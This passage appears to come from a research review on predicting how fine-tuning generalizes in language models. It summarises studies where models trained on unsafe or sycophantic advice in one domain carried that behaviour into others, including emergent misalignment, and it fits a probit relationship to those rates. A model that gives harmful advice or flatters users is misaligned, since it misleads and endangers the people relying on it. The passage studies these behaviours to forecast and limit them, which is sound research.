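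A more direct way to forecast behaviour is to put training examples in the prompt and ask the model an unrelated question. Its answer is usually a poor predictor of what fine-tuning will do outside the training domain. For instance, emergent misalignment appeared after fine-tuning on insecure code but not when the same kind of code was only in the prompt.

Researchers have tried training a model to predict its own generalization. They fine-tuned copies of a model on different kinds of bad advice and recorded each copy's answers on other topics. Then they trained the original model to give those answers after seeing only a few examples from the copy's training data. They used 50 topics for this training and 50 new ones for testing. A model with 4 billion parameters predicted the harmfulness of the answers more accurately than averages over topics did, but a model with 0.5 billion parameters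 did not.

The spread of bad advice is easy to forecast, because anyone who has seen it spread between a few topics could guess that it would spread to others. The same researchers wanted to test forecasts of generalization that would surprise a person, but they could not reproduce such generalization in models of up to 14 billion parameters. It is still unknown whether a model can predict these cases.

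### From the training domain to other domains

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, forecast from a measurement taken after training. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice in one domain and measured how often each model behaved that way there and in other domains. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

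The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The slope β shows how strongly the behaviour in the other domain increases with the behaviour in the trained one. These are the rates for two invented lines, both with α = −0.5:

| Rate in the trained domain | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.8 | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.4 |
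|---|---|---|
| 16% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 62% | 46% |
| 98% | 86% | 62% |

For each of 14 pairs of domains, one line fitted the results from all five models well (*R*² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). The researchers had varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², so the models must have learned almost nothing in some runs and a great deal in others, and a range this wide makes a high *R*² easier to get. In a more informative test, they fitted lines to four models and predicted the fifth, which gave a median *R*² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Individual models could differ greatly from the shared line. From extreme sports to medicine, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four.

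The line can be used only after the model has been fine-tuned, so it can't show beforehand whether a dataset is safe to train on. Once the slope and intercept have been estimated from other models, it can save the work of testing every new model in every domain.

The line also shows what training choices can achieve. Different settings for weight decay and LoRA hardly changed the slope for unsafe advice, and reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the behaviour in the trained domain. Updating only some layers did change the slope. In 48 of 50 comparisons, Mukherjee and colleagues found a lower slope when they trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three. For OLMo-3-7B trained on medicine and tested on extreme sports, the slope was 1.15 with the first three layers, 0.82 with all layers and 0.69 with the last three. As the invented lines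 show, a lower slope limits the spread only once the model has learned the behaviour well.

Sycophancy followed nearly the same line whichever layers were trained, at about the same rate in every domain. The reason for the difference is unknown. Adding an "unsafe" direction to the activations had the most effect in the middle of the network, so the explanation isn't simply that unsafe behaviour is located in early layers.

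The relationship cannot hold for every kind of training. Soligo and colleagues' narrow model gave bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned, and most of Yang and Park's transformers learned the angle task within each group of cities but not across groups. The relationship therefore seems to apply when ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model a general way of answering and the model is tested on other requests for advice. It may not extend to new skills, or to a model that misbehaves only when a prompt looks like its training data.

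### Whether one test set is enough

A forecast can also look more or less accurate depending on the test used to check it. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined how far results on one out-of-distribution test carry over to another. They fine-tuned eight models from three families on up to 128 sentence pairs from MNLI or a similar dataset, SNLI, and tested them on seven other datasets throughout training.

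Scores on different tests tend to rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, they predicted each out-of-distribution score from the model's score on ordinary test examples at the same point in training, and kept only the error of the prediction:

$$e_{d,t} = s_{d,t} - f_d(s_{\text{ordinary},t})$$

where *s* is accuracy, *d* is the test set and *t* is the checkpoint. They then correlated these errors between test sets. A positive correlation means that when a model does unexpectedly well on one test, it also tends to do unexpectedly well on the other.

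They found no consistent pattern. Two of the tests, HANS (the template test on which McCoy and colleagues found BERT's errors) and PAWS, contain pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. A model that stopped relying on word overlap should improve on both. But for OLMo2 models fine-tuned on MNLI, the correlation between scores on the two was −0.28 with 7 billion parameters, 0.59 with 13 billion and −0.49 with 32 billion.

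Some of this is probably noise, because each correlation comes from only three training runs and the 13-billion-parameter model scored just 51.3% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. SmolLM, a newer model, had more consistently positive correlations than an older model of similar size. But even models that did well on some tests often scored low on others. After fine-tuning on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing also gives 50%.

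A forecast that this OPT model would generalize would have been right on MNLI and wrong on PAWS. Wang and colleagues tested each preference with variants of a single question, such as "What is your favorite animal?", so their forecasts are particularly exposed to this problem. A model that answers "panda" 30% of the time might show no preference for pandas when it writes a story or recommends a zoo. Liu and colleagues used 11,188 scenarios, so a few unusual ones are very unlikely to have produced their correlation of 0.45, but every scenario was a choice between two values. Testing the same forecasts on other kinds of task would show how much of the correlation depends on that format.
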